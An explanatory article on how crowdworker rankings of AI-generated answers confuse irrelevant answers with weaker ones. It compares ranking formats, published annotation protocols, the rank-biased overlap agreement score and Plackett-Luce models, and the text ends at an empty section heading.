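# Crowdworker rankings of AI-generated answers: separating irrelevant answers from weaker ones

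## What a ranking of AI answers records, and the two failures it can confuse

A ranking of AI answers orders several AI-written answers to the same question from best to worst. Researchers collect these rankings to learn which system people prefer, and AI companies train new models on them. Crowdworkers, people whom researchers recruit through an online labour platform and pay for short tasks, do much of the ranking. A ranking shows which answers a rater prefers but not whether the rater would accept any of them, because raters number five answers from 1 to 5 whether all are excellent or all are useless.

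### Who ranks the answers, and why people still do it

For two decades the best-known platform for this work was Amazon Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005 and closed on 30 September 2026. According to Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, it once had more than 500,000 registered workers, some of whom, Kauffman included, relied on it as a full-time job. They filled in surveys, moderated content and produced training data for AI. Typical pay was a few cents a task, according to TechRadar's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after 21 years*, which lists Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific among the newer firms that recruit people for AI training. For *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025) paid 12 Prolific workers £3 each for about 20 minutes of ranking AI-written explanations, three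 at a time.

AI models can now grade answers too, and researchers increasingly let them. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, surveyed the main computational linguistics conferences from 2023 to 2025. By their automated count, 192 of 289 papers on long generated texts at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics used human evaluation in 2023 (66%), against 351 of 806 in 2025 (44%). People are still needed to check the model judges, a job that models cannot take over. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) goes further and calls having one language model judge another circular, and therefore invalid. That seems too strong where researchers have compared the judge's verdicts with people's, but the comparison requires good human verdicts. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026)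 points out that a model judge that agrees closely with careless human answers has only reproduced the carelessness.

### Ranking, rating and choosing between two

Researchers commonly ask people to compare answers in one of three ways. In a rating task, the rater gives each answer a score, such as 1 to 7. In a pairwise task, the rater sees two answers and picks one. In a ranking task, the rater puts three or more answers in order. Many rating tasks use a Likert scale, a numbered scale of agreement or quality. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation methods, cites a count in which 82 of 147 studies used such scales, making them the most popular method for rating generated text.

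The advantage of a rating scale is that a rater who thinks all five answers are useless can give each of them a 1. The weakness is that raters use scales differently, so one person's 5 may be another's 3, and scores often bunch together. Ranking avoids both problems by making the rater compare the answers directly, but it can also force the rater to record differences they do not see. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) reports that, in a test on machine-written summaries, ranking was more reliable than a Likert scale for judging coherence but not for judging repetition. Most summaries had hardly any repetition and received the top score of 7. Raters who had to rank them without ties were therefore ordering texts that were about equally good, and the resulting order was, in the paper's words, "potentially arbitrary". The choice of method may matter less for comparing whole systems. *Repairing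 the Cracked Foundation* cites a comparison in which direct scores and relative rankings put the systems in very similar order.

Pairwise choice is the simplest of the tasks, and a ranking is in effect a set of pairwise choices. Ranking five answers, for example, settles the order of ten pairs. OpenAI researchers used this to collect data faster when they built InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that raters ranked four to nine answers at a time, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per question. The researchers then trained a reward model, a program that scores each answer, to tend to score the preferred answer in each pair higher.

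The training used only the difference between the two scores in a pair. Adding ten points to every score would leave those differences unchanged, and the reward model would fit the data equally well, so no particular score means "good enough". The researchers had to set the zero themselves, which they did by shifting the scores so that answers written by their own raters averaged 0. They used a separate yes-or-no question to find out whether an answer had failed to follow the instruction at all.

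Pairwise tasks can avoid the problem by allowing ties, but a single "tie" option doesn't distinguish two good answers from two bad ones. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a comparison of synthetic speech in Indian languages, gave raters separate "Both Good" and "Both Bad" options for this or a similar reason.

### Two ways for an answer to fail

An answer can be bad in two ways. A relevance failure is an answer that does not address the question, however well written it is. A quality failure addresses the question but is worse than it could be, for example because it is incomplete, unclear or partly wrong. The difference matters for improving a system. A system whose answers miss the question may have misread it or looked up the wrong material. If the answers address the question badly, the system may lack knowledge or explain things carelessly, and reading questions better would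 do little to improve its answers.

Good prose can hide a relevance failure, and whether raters notice depends partly on what they are shown. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) describes a contest for text-generating systems in which crowdworkers ranked the same outputs in two separate tasks. Workers saw only the texts when ranking naturalness, but when ranking quality they also saw the structured facts that each text was supposed to express. A smooth sentence about the wrong facts could do well in the naturalness task, because workers had no facts to check it against.

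Suppose someone asks: "How do I get red wine out of a wool jumper?" A crowdworker sees five answers.

- **The good answer** tells the reader to blot the stain without rubbing, to work in cool water with a little wool detergent, and to dry the jumper flat.
- **The adequate answer** says to rinse the stain in cold water. This is sensible but thin.
- **The bleach answer** recommends a hot soak in chlorine bleach, which might rescue a white cotton shirt and would ruin wool.
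- **The lamb answer** is a polished paragraph on choosing a red wine to go with roast lamb.
- **The nonsense answer** reads: "Wool the wine until seven, then jumper is poured."

The adequate answer and the bleach answer are quality failures, one mild and one severe. The lamb answer and the nonsense are relevance failures, although the lamb answer is much better written than the adequate one. The boundary is not always clear. Some raters will want to call the bleach answer irrelevant because it addresses a question about cotton that nobody asked. Instructions can settle such cases by specifying that bad advice about the stain is still relevant.

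### The same opinion in four formats

The rating form determines what the researchers learn from a rater who holds exactly the view above and would order the five answers as listed.

In a forced full ranking, the rater must fill every rank before moving on. In a second format, the rater must choose a first-place answer but may leave either of the two ranks below it blank, and any answer without a rank is unranked. In a third, the rater ranks all the answers and then drags a line to separate the relevant ones from the irrelevant ones below. In the fourth, the rater first responds yes or no to "Does this address the question?" for each answer, then ranks only the answers that pass.

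The table below gives the data from each format for the batch of five and for a batch with no relevant answers, which consists of the lamb answer, the nonsense, and a fluent paragraph on how farmers shear sheep. In this example, raters are instructed to leave an optional slot empty when no relevant answer remains.

| Format | Batch of five | Batch with nothing relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Forced full ranking | 1 good, 2 adequate, 3 bleach, 4 lamb, 5 nonsense | 1 lamb, 2 sheep, 3 nonsense |
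| Required first rank, two optional ranks | 1 good, 2 adequate, 3 bleach; lamb and nonsense unranked | 1 lamb, 2 blank, 3 blank; sheep and nonsense unranked |
| Full ranking with a movable line | good, adequate, bleach, LINE, lamb, nonsense | LINE, lamb, sheep, nonsense |
| Relevance question, then ranking | yes: good, adequate, bleach; no: lamb, nonsense; then 1 good, 2 adequate, 3 bleach | no: lamb, sheep, nonsense; no ranking |

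The forced full ranking of the first batch orders all ten pairs of answers but doesn't record relevance. An analyst who sees only the ranks cannot tell that the third-place answer gives bad advice about wool and the fourth gives none. The movable line adds this information with one more action by the rater. The relevance question adds it too, but it requires five extra judgments and loses the order of the lamb answer and the nonsense, though that loss probably matters little.

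The extra judgments may be worth paying for. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* reports that people's judgments on different criteria become less entangled when researchers collect them in separate tasks, though running several tasks costs more. The benefit may be smaller when a relevance question and a ranking appear on the same screen, because they are not fully separate tasks.

The format with optional ranks falls in between. Its three filled slots order three pairs directly. If the analyst assumes that every unranked answer is worse than every ranked one, they order six more, and only the lamb answer and the nonsense remain unordered relative to each other. But the meaning of a blank depends on the instructions. Under instructions to leave a slot empty when no *acceptable* answer remained, the same rater would have stopped after the adequate answer, leaving the bleach answer unranked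 along with the lamb answer and the nonsense. The rater's acceptability threshold, the point below which answers are not worth ranking, would have moved up one place even though the rater's opinion of the answers had not changed.

Readers of published studies often cannot check which instruction applied. Mei and colleagues found that only about half of the papers they examined included the guidelines for human evaluation. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, examined 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers and found that authors often left out how they trained and paid their annotators, especially in studies that evaluated models.

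Pay and working conditions can affect whether workers leave slots blank. A worker who earns the same for one filled slot as for three has a reason to stop early. But a worker who fears rejection may fill every slot so that the form looks complete. Kauffman lists mass rejections of completed work among the problems on Mechanical Turk.

### Where the data can mislead

The second batch shows the problem with requiring a first-place answer. None of its answers addresses the question, but the lamb answer takes first place because one of them must. In the format with optional ranks, the record shows one ranked answer and two blanks, the same pattern that a batch with the good answer and two irrelevant ones would produce. An analyst who counts first places would credit the lamb answer with a win in both of the formats that require a first rank without asking about relevance. One reason to require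 a first rank is that a form with only optional slots lets a hurried worker submit an empty page. A button marked "none of these answers the question" would also make the worker do something before moving on, and it would keep the lamb answer out of first place.

An answer can also go unranked because there was no room for it. If the nonsense in the batch of five is replaced with another adequate answer, one that says to take the jumper to a dry cleaner, four answers address the question but there are only three slots. The rater fills them with the good answer and the two adequate ones, leaving the bleach and lamb answers unranked. The rater considers the bleach answer relevant and the lamb answer irrelevant, but both are recorded the same way. Anyone who reads "unranked" as "irrelevant" will therefore count the bleach answer as a relevance failure. A blank slot would have shown that the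 rater could have ranked another answer and chose not to. When all the slots are full, the missing ranks show only that the rater preferred three other answers.

The movable line avoids both problems, provided that raters can drag it all the way to the top. However, it works only if every off-topic answer ranks below every on-topic one. A sensible rater might rank the lamb answer above the bleach answer, because the lamb answer wastes a minute of the reader's time while the bleach answer destroys the jumper. The order is then good, adequate, lamb, bleach, nonsense, and there is no correct place for the line. A line above the lamb answer marks the bleach answer as irrelevant, a line below the bleach answer marks the lamb answer as relevant, and a line between them makes both mistakes.

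Written instructions do not always determine which answer should rank higher. LAION's *Ranking assistant replies*, the guidance for a full ranking in the Open Assistant chatbot project, puts two requirements first: a reply must fulfil the request and contain no factual inaccuracies. The lamb answer breaks one requirement and the bleach answer breaks the other, or arguably both, so raters who follow the guidance could still rank the two answers in opposite orders.

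Asking about relevance separately lets this rater say that the bleach answer addresses the question and the lamb answer does not. The rater then ranks only the good, adequate and bleach answers, so they cannot record that the bleach answer is more harmful than the lamb answer. If an analyst later merges the two steps into one list, placing every irrelevant answer below every relevant one, the bleach answer will rank above the lamb answer, even though the rater believes it is worse.

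## Published ranking protocols and what raters were told

At least one research team has used the movable line with crowdworkers. In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023), Mechanical Turk workers ranked 13 AI answers to the same question, then dragged a black bar above the unacceptable ones. The researchers also published the text workers saw on their screens, what they were paid and how they were chosen, so readers can check what the bar could record.

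### How Koo and colleagues chose and paid their workers

Koo and colleagues tested whether language models can judge other models' answers fairly, using human rankings for comparison. They took 25 questions from ELI5, which gathers questions from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms, and 25 from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning. Thirteen models answered each question in at most 128 tokens, or roughly 100 English words.

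Workers needed a US high school diploma and an approval rate (the share of their past work that clients had accepted) of at least 99%. They then earned $3 for a trial round with five questions and five short answers to each. The researchers checked every submission by hand to see whether the worker had followed the guidelines, applied the ranking criteria and placed the bar properly. They ran the trial several times and kept six workers. They do not say how many people took the trial or what counted as placing the bar properly.

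The trial was much easier than the job, because ranking 13 answers involves ordering 78 pairs, compared with 10 in the trial. Workers who passed had probably understood the instructions, but they had not shown that they could rank 13 answers.

The six workers then ranked all 50 sets in five rounds, producing 300 rankings. They took 5.8 minutes per set on average and earned about $1.05 for each, or nearly $11 an hour, plus bonuses of at least $5 a round for good work. They spent about 27 seconds per answer, including sorting, which is enough time to read a full-length answer about once.

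### One bar for two failures

Koo and colleagues asked workers to rank answers by how fluent and reasonable they were as responses to the question, and by how well they agreed with an on-screen reference answer, which the instructions described as one possible answer. Workers then had to place a bar in the ranking above any answer that "is not relevant to the instruction/reference sentences and does not sound reasonable". Every answer below the bar would count as both "non-reasonable" and "irrelevant". If all the answers sounded good, the bar could go at the bottom. The instructions did not cover the case where every answer was bad, although a worker could presumably have dragged the bar to the top.

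The word "and" makes the rule ambiguous. In the wine-stain example, the bleach answer is relevant but not reasonable, and the lamb answer is reasonable prose but not relevant. A worker who takes the instruction literally will put only the nonsense answer below the bar, because only it fails on both counts. A worker who takes it to mean "not relevant or not reasonable" will put the bleach, lamb and nonsense answers there. Two workers with the same opinion of all five answers could therefore reject different numbers of them.

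The reference answer adds to the confusion. One of the study's questions was whether Queen Elizabeth I read the works of Jean-Paul Sartre. She died in 1603, some 300 years before he was born. An answer claiming that she admired his novels would be relevant but wrong, which is a quality failure. But it would also contradict the reference answer, so a worker could reasonably put it below the bar, where it would count as irrelevant. The study had 25 yes-or-no questions, so workers may have seen many such answers.

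Koo and colleagues do not report where the workers put the bar, so it is hard to know how much this mattered. Six workers and 50 sets should have produced 300 bar positions, but the paper gives no average position, no share of each model's answers that fell below the bar, and no measure of whether workers agreed about it. The researchers used the bar to choose workers in the trial round, but their published results use only the order of the answers.

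That is a waste of useful data. Even a bar that merges two failures would have shown how often a first-place answer was unacceptable.

### How rank-biased overlap works

To measure agreement between two rankings, Koo and colleagues used rank-biased overlap (RBO), a score that Webber, Moffat and Zobel published in 2010 for comparing ranked lists such as search results. The calculation moves down both lists together. At depth 1 it compares the two first places, at depth 2 the two top twos, and so on. At each depth, it takes the share of answers that appear in both top groups. It then adds up these shares, giving less weight to each further depth:

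RBO = (1 − p) × (A₁ + p·A₂ + p²·A₃ + … + p¹²·A₁₃)

Here A₁ is the share at depth 1, A₂ the share at depth 2, and so on to A₁₃. The number p, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights shrink. Koo and colleagues used a p of about 0.8, so each depth has about 80% of the weight of the one before.

Suppose one rater orders the wine-stain answers as good, adequate, bleach, lamb, nonsense. A second rater, who knows less about wool, puts the bleach answer second and the adequate answer third. The table shows how to calculate their score.

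| Depth | Answers in both top groups | Share | Weight | Share × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 1 of 2 | 0.5 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 | 0.128 | 0.128 |
| 4 | 4 of 4 | 1 | 0.102 | 0.102 |
| 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 | 0.082 | 0.082 |
| Total | | | 0.672 | 0.592 |

The raters score 0.592. Two identical lists of five would score only 0.672, because the rest of the weight is assigned to positions after the fifth. The effect is smaller with 13 answers. Under Koo and colleagues' published formula, two identical lists of 13 score 0.945, and two lists in random order score about 0.31 on average. They describe the scale as running from 0 to 1, but the meaningful range for these lists is much narrower.

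Koo and colleagues assumed that workers would put the best texts in the first five ranks, so they chose p to give those ranks about 86% of the weight. The first five depths account for 67%, and the other 19 points come from counting the top five answers again at every later depth. Disagreements near the top therefore lower the score far more than disagreements near the bottom. If two raters rank 13 answers and disagree only about the order of the first two, the score falls by 0.2, compared with 0.0014, about 140 times less, if they disagree only about the order of the last two.

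This weighting is suitable for measuring whether raters agree on the best answers. It is poor at measuring whether they agree on relevance, because most raters will rank irrelevant answers low, where disagreements count for less. In the batch of five, swapping the good and adequate answers, which both address the question, lowers the agreement score by 0.2. The score falls by only 0.043 when the bleach and lamb answers are swapped, even though only one of them addresses the question.

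The formula also has no term for the bar. Two workers who put 13 answers in the same order would get the highest possible agreement score even if one put the bar at the bottom, accepting every answer, and the other put it at the top, rejecting every answer.

### How far the rankings agreed

The six workers' rankings had an average overlap of 0.54. Koo and colleagues call this a "modest but reasonable" consensus in their results but "fairly subpar" in their limitations, where they suggest that ranking so many answers at once may have been too hard. The second description seems closer, because if 0.31 is chance and 0.945 is perfect agreement, 0.54 is a little over a third of the way between them.

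The workers also split into two groups, which the average doesn't show. Two of them agreed with each other much more than any other pair did, at 0.69, but their agreement with the other four averaged only 0.49. Those four averaged 0.57 among themselves. The two groups may have read the instructions differently, or two people may have happened to share a taste, but six workers are too few to tell. Comparing the bar positions might have helped explain the split, since workers who read the rule differently should put the bar in different places.

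The average overlap between workers and AI models was 0.44, about a fifth of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Koo and colleagues concluded that models were not yet fair and reliable judges, a finding that is now dated because it concerns GPT-4, ChatGPT and their contemporaries. Even then, the two groups of larger models averaged 0.48 and 0.49, about as close to the workers as the two unusual workers were to the other four. The two groups of smaller models averaged 0.37 and 0.41, not far above chance.

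Another weakness of the comparison is that workers ranked all 13 answers at once, whereas the models judged two at a time and the researchers built each model's ranking by counting wins. This difference in tasks may explain some of the gap between people and models. The researchers also tested a tie option, but only with the models.

A second experiment in the same paper shows that the text on a form can sway even experienced workers. For each test, Koo and colleagues recruited 75 workers to compare pairs of answers. The workers had approval rates above 97% and more than 10,000 completed tasks, and had passed a qualifying round. In one test, the form included an invented statistic that 85% of people believed one answer was better. Workers followed the supposed majority in 47% of pairs, against about 25% for someone choosing at random. In another, the form included an irrelevant sentence about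 one of the systems, such as a remark that it liked apples and oranges. Workers favoured that system in 35% of pairs. Instructions about when to reject an answer probably affect workers at least as much.

### A ranking with no way to reject

The Prolific workers in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* had no minimum standard for explanations to meet. For each claim, they saw two pieces of evidence, an AI system's verdict and three explanations of why the system was certain or uncertain. They ranked the explanations from 1 to 3 on helpfulness, coverage, non-redundancy, consistency and overall quality. The researchers recruited native English speakers, gave them a practice example, and removed anyone who failed the two attention checks added to each person's ten claims. With twelve items in about 20 minutes, participants had at most 100 seconds to read each one and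 make five rankings.

The researchers asked participants to put the explanations in order as a general rule, but let them give two the same rank if they looked almost identical. The published averages show that participants did use shared ranks. Without ties, the ranks of three explanations add up to 6, but the average ranks add up to 5.48 for consistency and 5.8 for overall quality. Like a single "tie" option, a shared rank doesn't show whether both explanations were good or both were bad.

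One criterion, non-redundancy, does mention relevance. Participants had to judge whether an explanation contained anything "redundant/repeated/not relevant to the claim and the fact check". An explanation that makes a good point twice and one that includes irrelevant material would both rank low. The criterion also concerns stray material within an explanation, not whether the explanation as a whole addresses the claim.

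The workers agreed very little. Of the 20 values of Kendall's W that the study reports, 18 are below 0.16, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). The study adapted its ranking task from *Generating Fact Checking Explanations* (2020), which also found low agreement and attributed it partly to annotators' tendency to rank explanations as ties.

In the headline result, the new method's explanations ranked first for overall quality 68% of the time, against 33% for the ordinary method. The 68% figure is close to the roughly 67% expected from random ranking, because two of the three explanations in each set came from versions of the new method. The result for non-redundancy is stronger, at 76%.

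### Draws between two bad answers

Raters who compare only two answers can't leave lower ranks empty, so they need a separate option to say they dislike both. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) compared 30 AI models in ten Indian languages using workers from Karya, an Indian data company. Workers saw two answers on a smartphone and chose the first, the second or "Both are equal".

In the paper's main text, the third option means that the answers are equally good or equally bad, but the workers' guidelines were narrower. If both answers were good, workers had to pick the better one. They could choose "Both are equal" only if necessary, when they couldn't analyse the answers or when both were "blunders or garbage and not at all related to the prompt". If one answer was 30–40% relevant, with some repetition or small spelling mistakes, and the other was garbage, workers could choose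 the partly relevant one.

These rules lead to "Both are equal" when a worker compares the lamb answer with the nonsense answer, and also when the worker cannot understand the pair. They may also lead there when both answers address the question but give disastrous advice, depending on whether the worker thinks a "blunder" has to be off the subject. Three workers judged each pair, and the researchers took the majority vote but recorded a tie when all three chose different options. A tie in the final data can therefore mean that two workers had firm and opposite preferences.

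Workers also had to record a spoken reason of 20 to 35 seconds for each choice. Someone could use the recordings to separate these cases, but the researchers calculated the models' scores from the votes alone.

Workers had few reasons for choosing a draw, so they still picked a winner in 53% of the pairs where both answers contained hallucinations (invented facts). GPT-4 picked a winner in 87% of the same pairs. The workers were following their instructions, since an answer can contain an invented fact and still be the better of the two.

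In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026) separated ties between good answers from ties between bad ones, at least at first. They used human judgments to check the automatic scoring of their test, which measured whether misleading hints turn a model's right answers into wrong ones. The annotators had degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics and could see the correct answer. They chose between four labels: A is better, B is better, "Tie" for two equally good answers, and "Both bad / cannot judge".

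The fourth label applies when both answers are wrong, both are malformed, or the annotator could not judge the item reliably. The last case may mean that the question was unclear, not that the answers were bad. Annotators used the label for 8.3% of the 1,500 pairs, but it does not show how many of those pairs had bad answers and how many were just hard to judge. Annotators could add a note and a confidence score from 1 to 3, but the researchers used the notes only for quality control.

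Each system's win rate counted both "Tie" and "Both bad / cannot judge" as half a win for each side. This is reasonable for the study's purpose, because two wrong answers are equally wrong and the automatic scoring should treat them alike. But the win rates cannot show whether a system is good enough, because a draw between two good answers counts the same as a draw between two bad ones.

### Flagging non-answers before comparing

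*CLAPNQ* (Rosenthal, Sil and colleagues, 2024), which tested systems that answer questions from Wikipedia passages, came closer to the format in which raters answer a question about each answer before ranking them. Three in-house annotators, not crowdworkers, judged the answers to each question. They first flagged any answer that was an "I don't know" or completely incoherent. They then scored each answer from 1 to 4 on whether it was appropriate and on whether it was faithful to the passage. Finally, they compared the answers in pairs, with a "No preference" option that they had to use sparingly.

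The flag would catch the nonsense answer about wool and wine but not the lamb answer, which is coherent. It can also mark correct responses. A fifth of the questions in the evaluation had no answer in the passage, so "I don't know" was the right response to them, and an analyst who counted every flag as a failure would penalise systems for giving it.

The lamb answer's irrelevance would have to show up in the appropriateness score. For that score, annotators judged whether the response looked "appropriate, useful, concise, and complete", without using the passage. An irrelevant answer should score low, but so should a relevant one that is too long. Rosenthal and colleagues reported that annotators often marked long answers as less appropriate. When the systems received the right passage, annotators agreed on appropriateness 73% of the time, compared with 88% for faithfulness. The breadth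 of the appropriateness question may be one reason for the lower agreement.

Even so, the separate scores revealed a problem with the searches done by the researchers' own system, which the comparisons alone would have hidden. When the researchers gave the system the right passage, its answers scored 3.7 for both faithfulness and appropriateness. When it had to find passages for itself, faithfulness was 3.8 but appropriateness fell to 3.2. It was still copying accurately, but sometimes from passages that did not answer the question. Annotators rated its answers the least appropriate of the three sets they compared, yet preferred them most often. The researchers had asked them to consider faithfulness and naturalness when choosing, which may help explain the difference.

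Watts and colleagues also collected scores for single answers in a separate task. Workers could tick a checkbox for gibberish, which automatically gave the answer the lowest possible score. Otherwise, they scored the answer for language, invented facts and "task quality" (how well it did what the question asked). The AI judge's instructions listed "entirely irrelevant to the prompt" among the reasons for a task quality of 0, but the workers' guidelines reserved 0 for answers that were gibberish or "totally hallucinated". Workers therefore had no clear instruction for scoring an answer that was fluent and accurate but irrelevant. This difference in wording could explain some of the disagreement between people and the AI judge on this task.

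None of these studies let raters leave a lower rank blank, so they don't show how crowdworkers use optional ranks. The table compares what the studies' forms recorded. It also includes the yes-or-no question that OpenAI's researchers asked raters in addition to collecting rankings for InstructGPT.

| Protocol | What raters could record | Does the data keep relevance failures and quality failures apart? |
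|---|---|---|
| Koo and colleagues | Full ranking of 13 answers, with a movable bar | No. Answers below the bar may be irrelevant, unreasonable or both. |
| *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* | Ranks from 1 to 3 on five criteria, with shared ranks | No. Raters could not reject an explanation, and one criterion merges repetition with irrelevance. |
| Watts and colleagues, pairs | First, second or "Both are equal" | No. A draw may mean two unrelated answers, a pair the worker could not analyse, or a split vote. |
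| Watts and colleagues, single answers | Gibberish checkbox and three scores | Partly. Gibberish is separate, but fluent answers to the wrong question are not. |
| Sun and colleagues | A, B, "Tie" or "Both bad / cannot judge" | No. The labels separate good draws from bad ones, but not wrong answers from irrelevant ones. |
| Rosenthal and colleagues | Flag for non-answers, two scores, then pairwise choices | Partly. Incoherent answers and "I don't know" are separate, but a low score for appropriateness may mean irrelevant, incomplete or too long. |
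| InstructGPT | Full ranking, and a yes-or-no question on whether each answer failed to follow the instruction | Mostly. An answer on the right subject can still fail the question by ignoring another part of the instruction. |

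## What forced and optional ranks can identify in principle

In statistics, data identify a quantity if an unlimited supply would leave only one possible value for it. Forced rankings identify how raters compare the answers in a batch, but even an unlimited number of them can't identify whether raters would accept any of those answers. Rankings with optional slots can identify this, provided researchers know something about why raters leave slots empty.

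### Forced rankings have no zero

The standard model for pairwise choices, the Bradley-Terry model, gives each answer a positive number, its worth, and predicts choices from those numbers:

Chance that A beats B = worth of A ÷ (worth of A + worth of B)

An answer with a worth of 4 beats an answer with a worth of 2 two-thirds of the time. The Plackett-Luce model extends this idea to rankings by assuming that the rater picks a first-place answer from the whole batch, then a second from those that remain, and so on. At each step, the chance of picking an answer is its worth divided by the total worth of the answers still available. *Modelling rankings in R* (2018), which presents software for fitting the model, traces it to an axiom that Duncan Luce published in 1959.

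Suppose the five wine-stain answers have worths of 4 (good), 2 (adequate), 1 (bleach), 0.5 (lamb) and 0.5 (nonsense). These add up to 8, so the good answer has a 4/8 chance of coming first. The other four add up to 4, so the adequate answer then has a 2/4 chance of coming next. The chance of getting all five in this order is 4/8 × 2/4 × 1/2 × 0.5/1, or 1/16.

If every worth is ten times larger, the chance becomes 40/80 × 20/40 × 10/20 × 5/10, which is still 1/16. The ten cancels in every fraction, so all 120 rankings of the five answers keep the same chance. A batch of good answers and a batch of bad ones can therefore produce identical forced rankings. With more raters, we could estimate the ratios between the worths more precisely, but not their absolute size.

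OpenAI's researchers faced the same gap with InstructGPT's reward model. A reward score works like the logarithm of a worth, so making every worth ten times larger adds about 2.3 to every score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that the added amount can differ from one question to the next without changing any predicted choice. OpenAI's researchers shifted every score by the same amount, so they could not guarantee that zero meant the same for a question about wine stains as for one about tax.

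The problem predates AI models. In *Comparative judgments as an alternative to ratings*, Bockenholt (2004) told psychologists that people can judge one item better than another without finding either attractive.

### Adding an option to stop

Suppose raters must fill the first rank but can stop any time after that. In the model, stopping can be one more item to choose, with a worth of 1. After a rater puts the good answer first, the worths of the other four answers add up to 4, so the chance of stopping next is 1/(4 + 1), or 1/5. If every answer's worth is ten times as large, the chance is 1/41.

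| | Worths of 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 | Worths ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the listed order in a forced ranking | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| Chance of stopping after the good answer | 1/5 | 1/41 |
| Chance of stopping after the good and adequate answers | 1/3 | 1/21 |

The two batches have the same forced rankings but different blanks. The movable line can record the same information as the blanks. *Choosing by means of approval-preferential voting. The path-revised approval choice* (2014) treats approving an option as preferring it to the status quo, which makes the line one more item in the ranking.

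Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, applied this idea to AI answers by letting raters reject every answer shown. Their score for an answer is the logarithm of the chance that a rater chooses it, minus the logarithm of the chance that the rater rejects every answer. An answer with a positive score is acceptable and one with a negative score is not. With the worths above, the adequate answer scores 0.69, the bleach answer 0 and the lamb answer −0.69.

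A zero of this kind depends on how readily workers choose the stop option. If the answers keep their original worths but the stop option has a worth of 0.1, the chance of stopping after the good answer is 0.1/4.1, which is again 1/41. Blanks can be rare because the answers are excellent or because workers are reluctant to leave a slot empty. Rho and Lee expect the threshold to vary with the question, since people tolerate small errors in a creative text that they would reject in a factual one. Researchers can therefore compare answers with the threshold for one question and one set of instructions, but a worth of 2 in one study need not equal a worth of 2 in another.

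Requiring a first rank weakens the evidence further, because workers never choose between their first-place answer and stopping. The model can place that answer on the scale only indirectly, from rankings in which it came second or third, or from comparisons with other answers that workers weighed against stopping.

Researchers can also lose the zero when they clean their data. Rho and Lee warn against rebalancing a dataset in which rejections are much rarer or more common than choices. If researchers delete half of the rejections, every answer appears to have twice its true worth relative to rejection, and the lamb answer rises from 0.5 to the edge of acceptability. In HelpSteer2-Preference, a set of human comparisons of AI answers, annotators could mark a pair as "Neither response is valid". According to Rho and Lee, the dataset's makers then excluded those pairs, which removed the labels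 that could have set a zero.

Rho and Lee tested their method only on simulated raters. For each of 1,000 film-review prompts, a system wrote 32 texts and chose the one with the highest score. In 210 cases the chosen text was unacceptable but had a positive score. A stricter threshold, combined with checking the texts in two batches of 16, cut this to 63. The simulated raters made their choices by the same formula the method relies on, so the test shows that the method can work when the formula is right, but it is not evidence that people stop this way.

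### How people stop in practice

The best evidence on when people actually stop ranking comes from voters and parents. *Statistical Models of Top-k Partial Orders* (Awadelkarim and Ugander, 2024) studies ballots from five San Francisco elections and two years of applications to the city's kindergartens. Voters could leave some candidates unranked, and parents could list as many of the 152 programmes as they liked. The paper compares six models of the resulting lists, three of which treat the end of the list as an extra item.

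The model with a single fixed worth for stopping, as in the calculation above, fitted worst. In that model, people become more likely to stop only because the best options run out. Letting the worth of stopping change from rank to rank improved the fit, and Awadelkarim and Ugander recommend it. But a changing worth makes the threshold harder to interpret. Suppose stopping has a worth of 1 for a tired worker after the first rank and 3 after the second. An answer with a worth of 2 is then above the threshold for the second slot but below it for the third.

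Another of the six models treated the length of a list as unrelated to the order of its options, and it fitted the kindergarten data about as well as any of the others. If crowdworkers behave like that, each deciding in advance to fill two slots, their blanks contain no information about the answers.

The San Francisco data cannot show whether lists get shorter when the options get worse, because everyone in a dataset chose from the same options. Researchers who study AI answers can test this directly by giving the same workers batches of answers already known to be good or bad and counting the ranks left blank in each.

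### When the slots run out

A rater who has filled every slot has not chosen to stop, so the probability of their ranking should not include a final factor for stopping. For example, the chance that a rater fills all three slots, in order, with the good, adequate and bleach answers is 4/8 × 2/5 × 1/3, or 1/15. The first choice is required, and the rater could have stopped at either of the next two. The chance of choosing to stop with the lamb and nonsense answers remaining is 1/2, but multiplying by it as well would treat the end of the form as a rejection of both answers.

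The unranked answers still count in the earlier steps, because the rater saw them and preferred others. *Bayesian mixture of Plackett-Luce models for partially ranked data* (2015) follows this rule and assumes that everything unranked belongs below everything ranked. In a form without a stop option, the chance of the same top three is then 4/8 × 2/4 × 1/2, or 1/8. *Modelling rankings in R* instead uses "partial ranking" to mean a complete ranking of a subset of the items. Under that reading, the rater compared only three answers, and the chance is 4/7 × 2/3, or 8/21. This is correct if the rater never saw the lamb and nonsense answers. If the rater did see them, the calculation ignores the rater's preference for the other three answers over both of them.

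For a simple count, researchers can report a range. Suppose 100 raters see the bleach answer. Fifty rank it, 30 leave it unranked with a slot still open, and 20 leave it unranked with every slot full. With unlimited slots, between 30 and 50 raters would have left it unranked. Dropping the 20 full forms gives a single figure of 37.5% (30 out of 80), which is probably too high because those 20 raters found three other answers worth ranking and so may be more lenient than the rest. A form with as many slots as answers avoids this problem.

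### A theorem about forced choices

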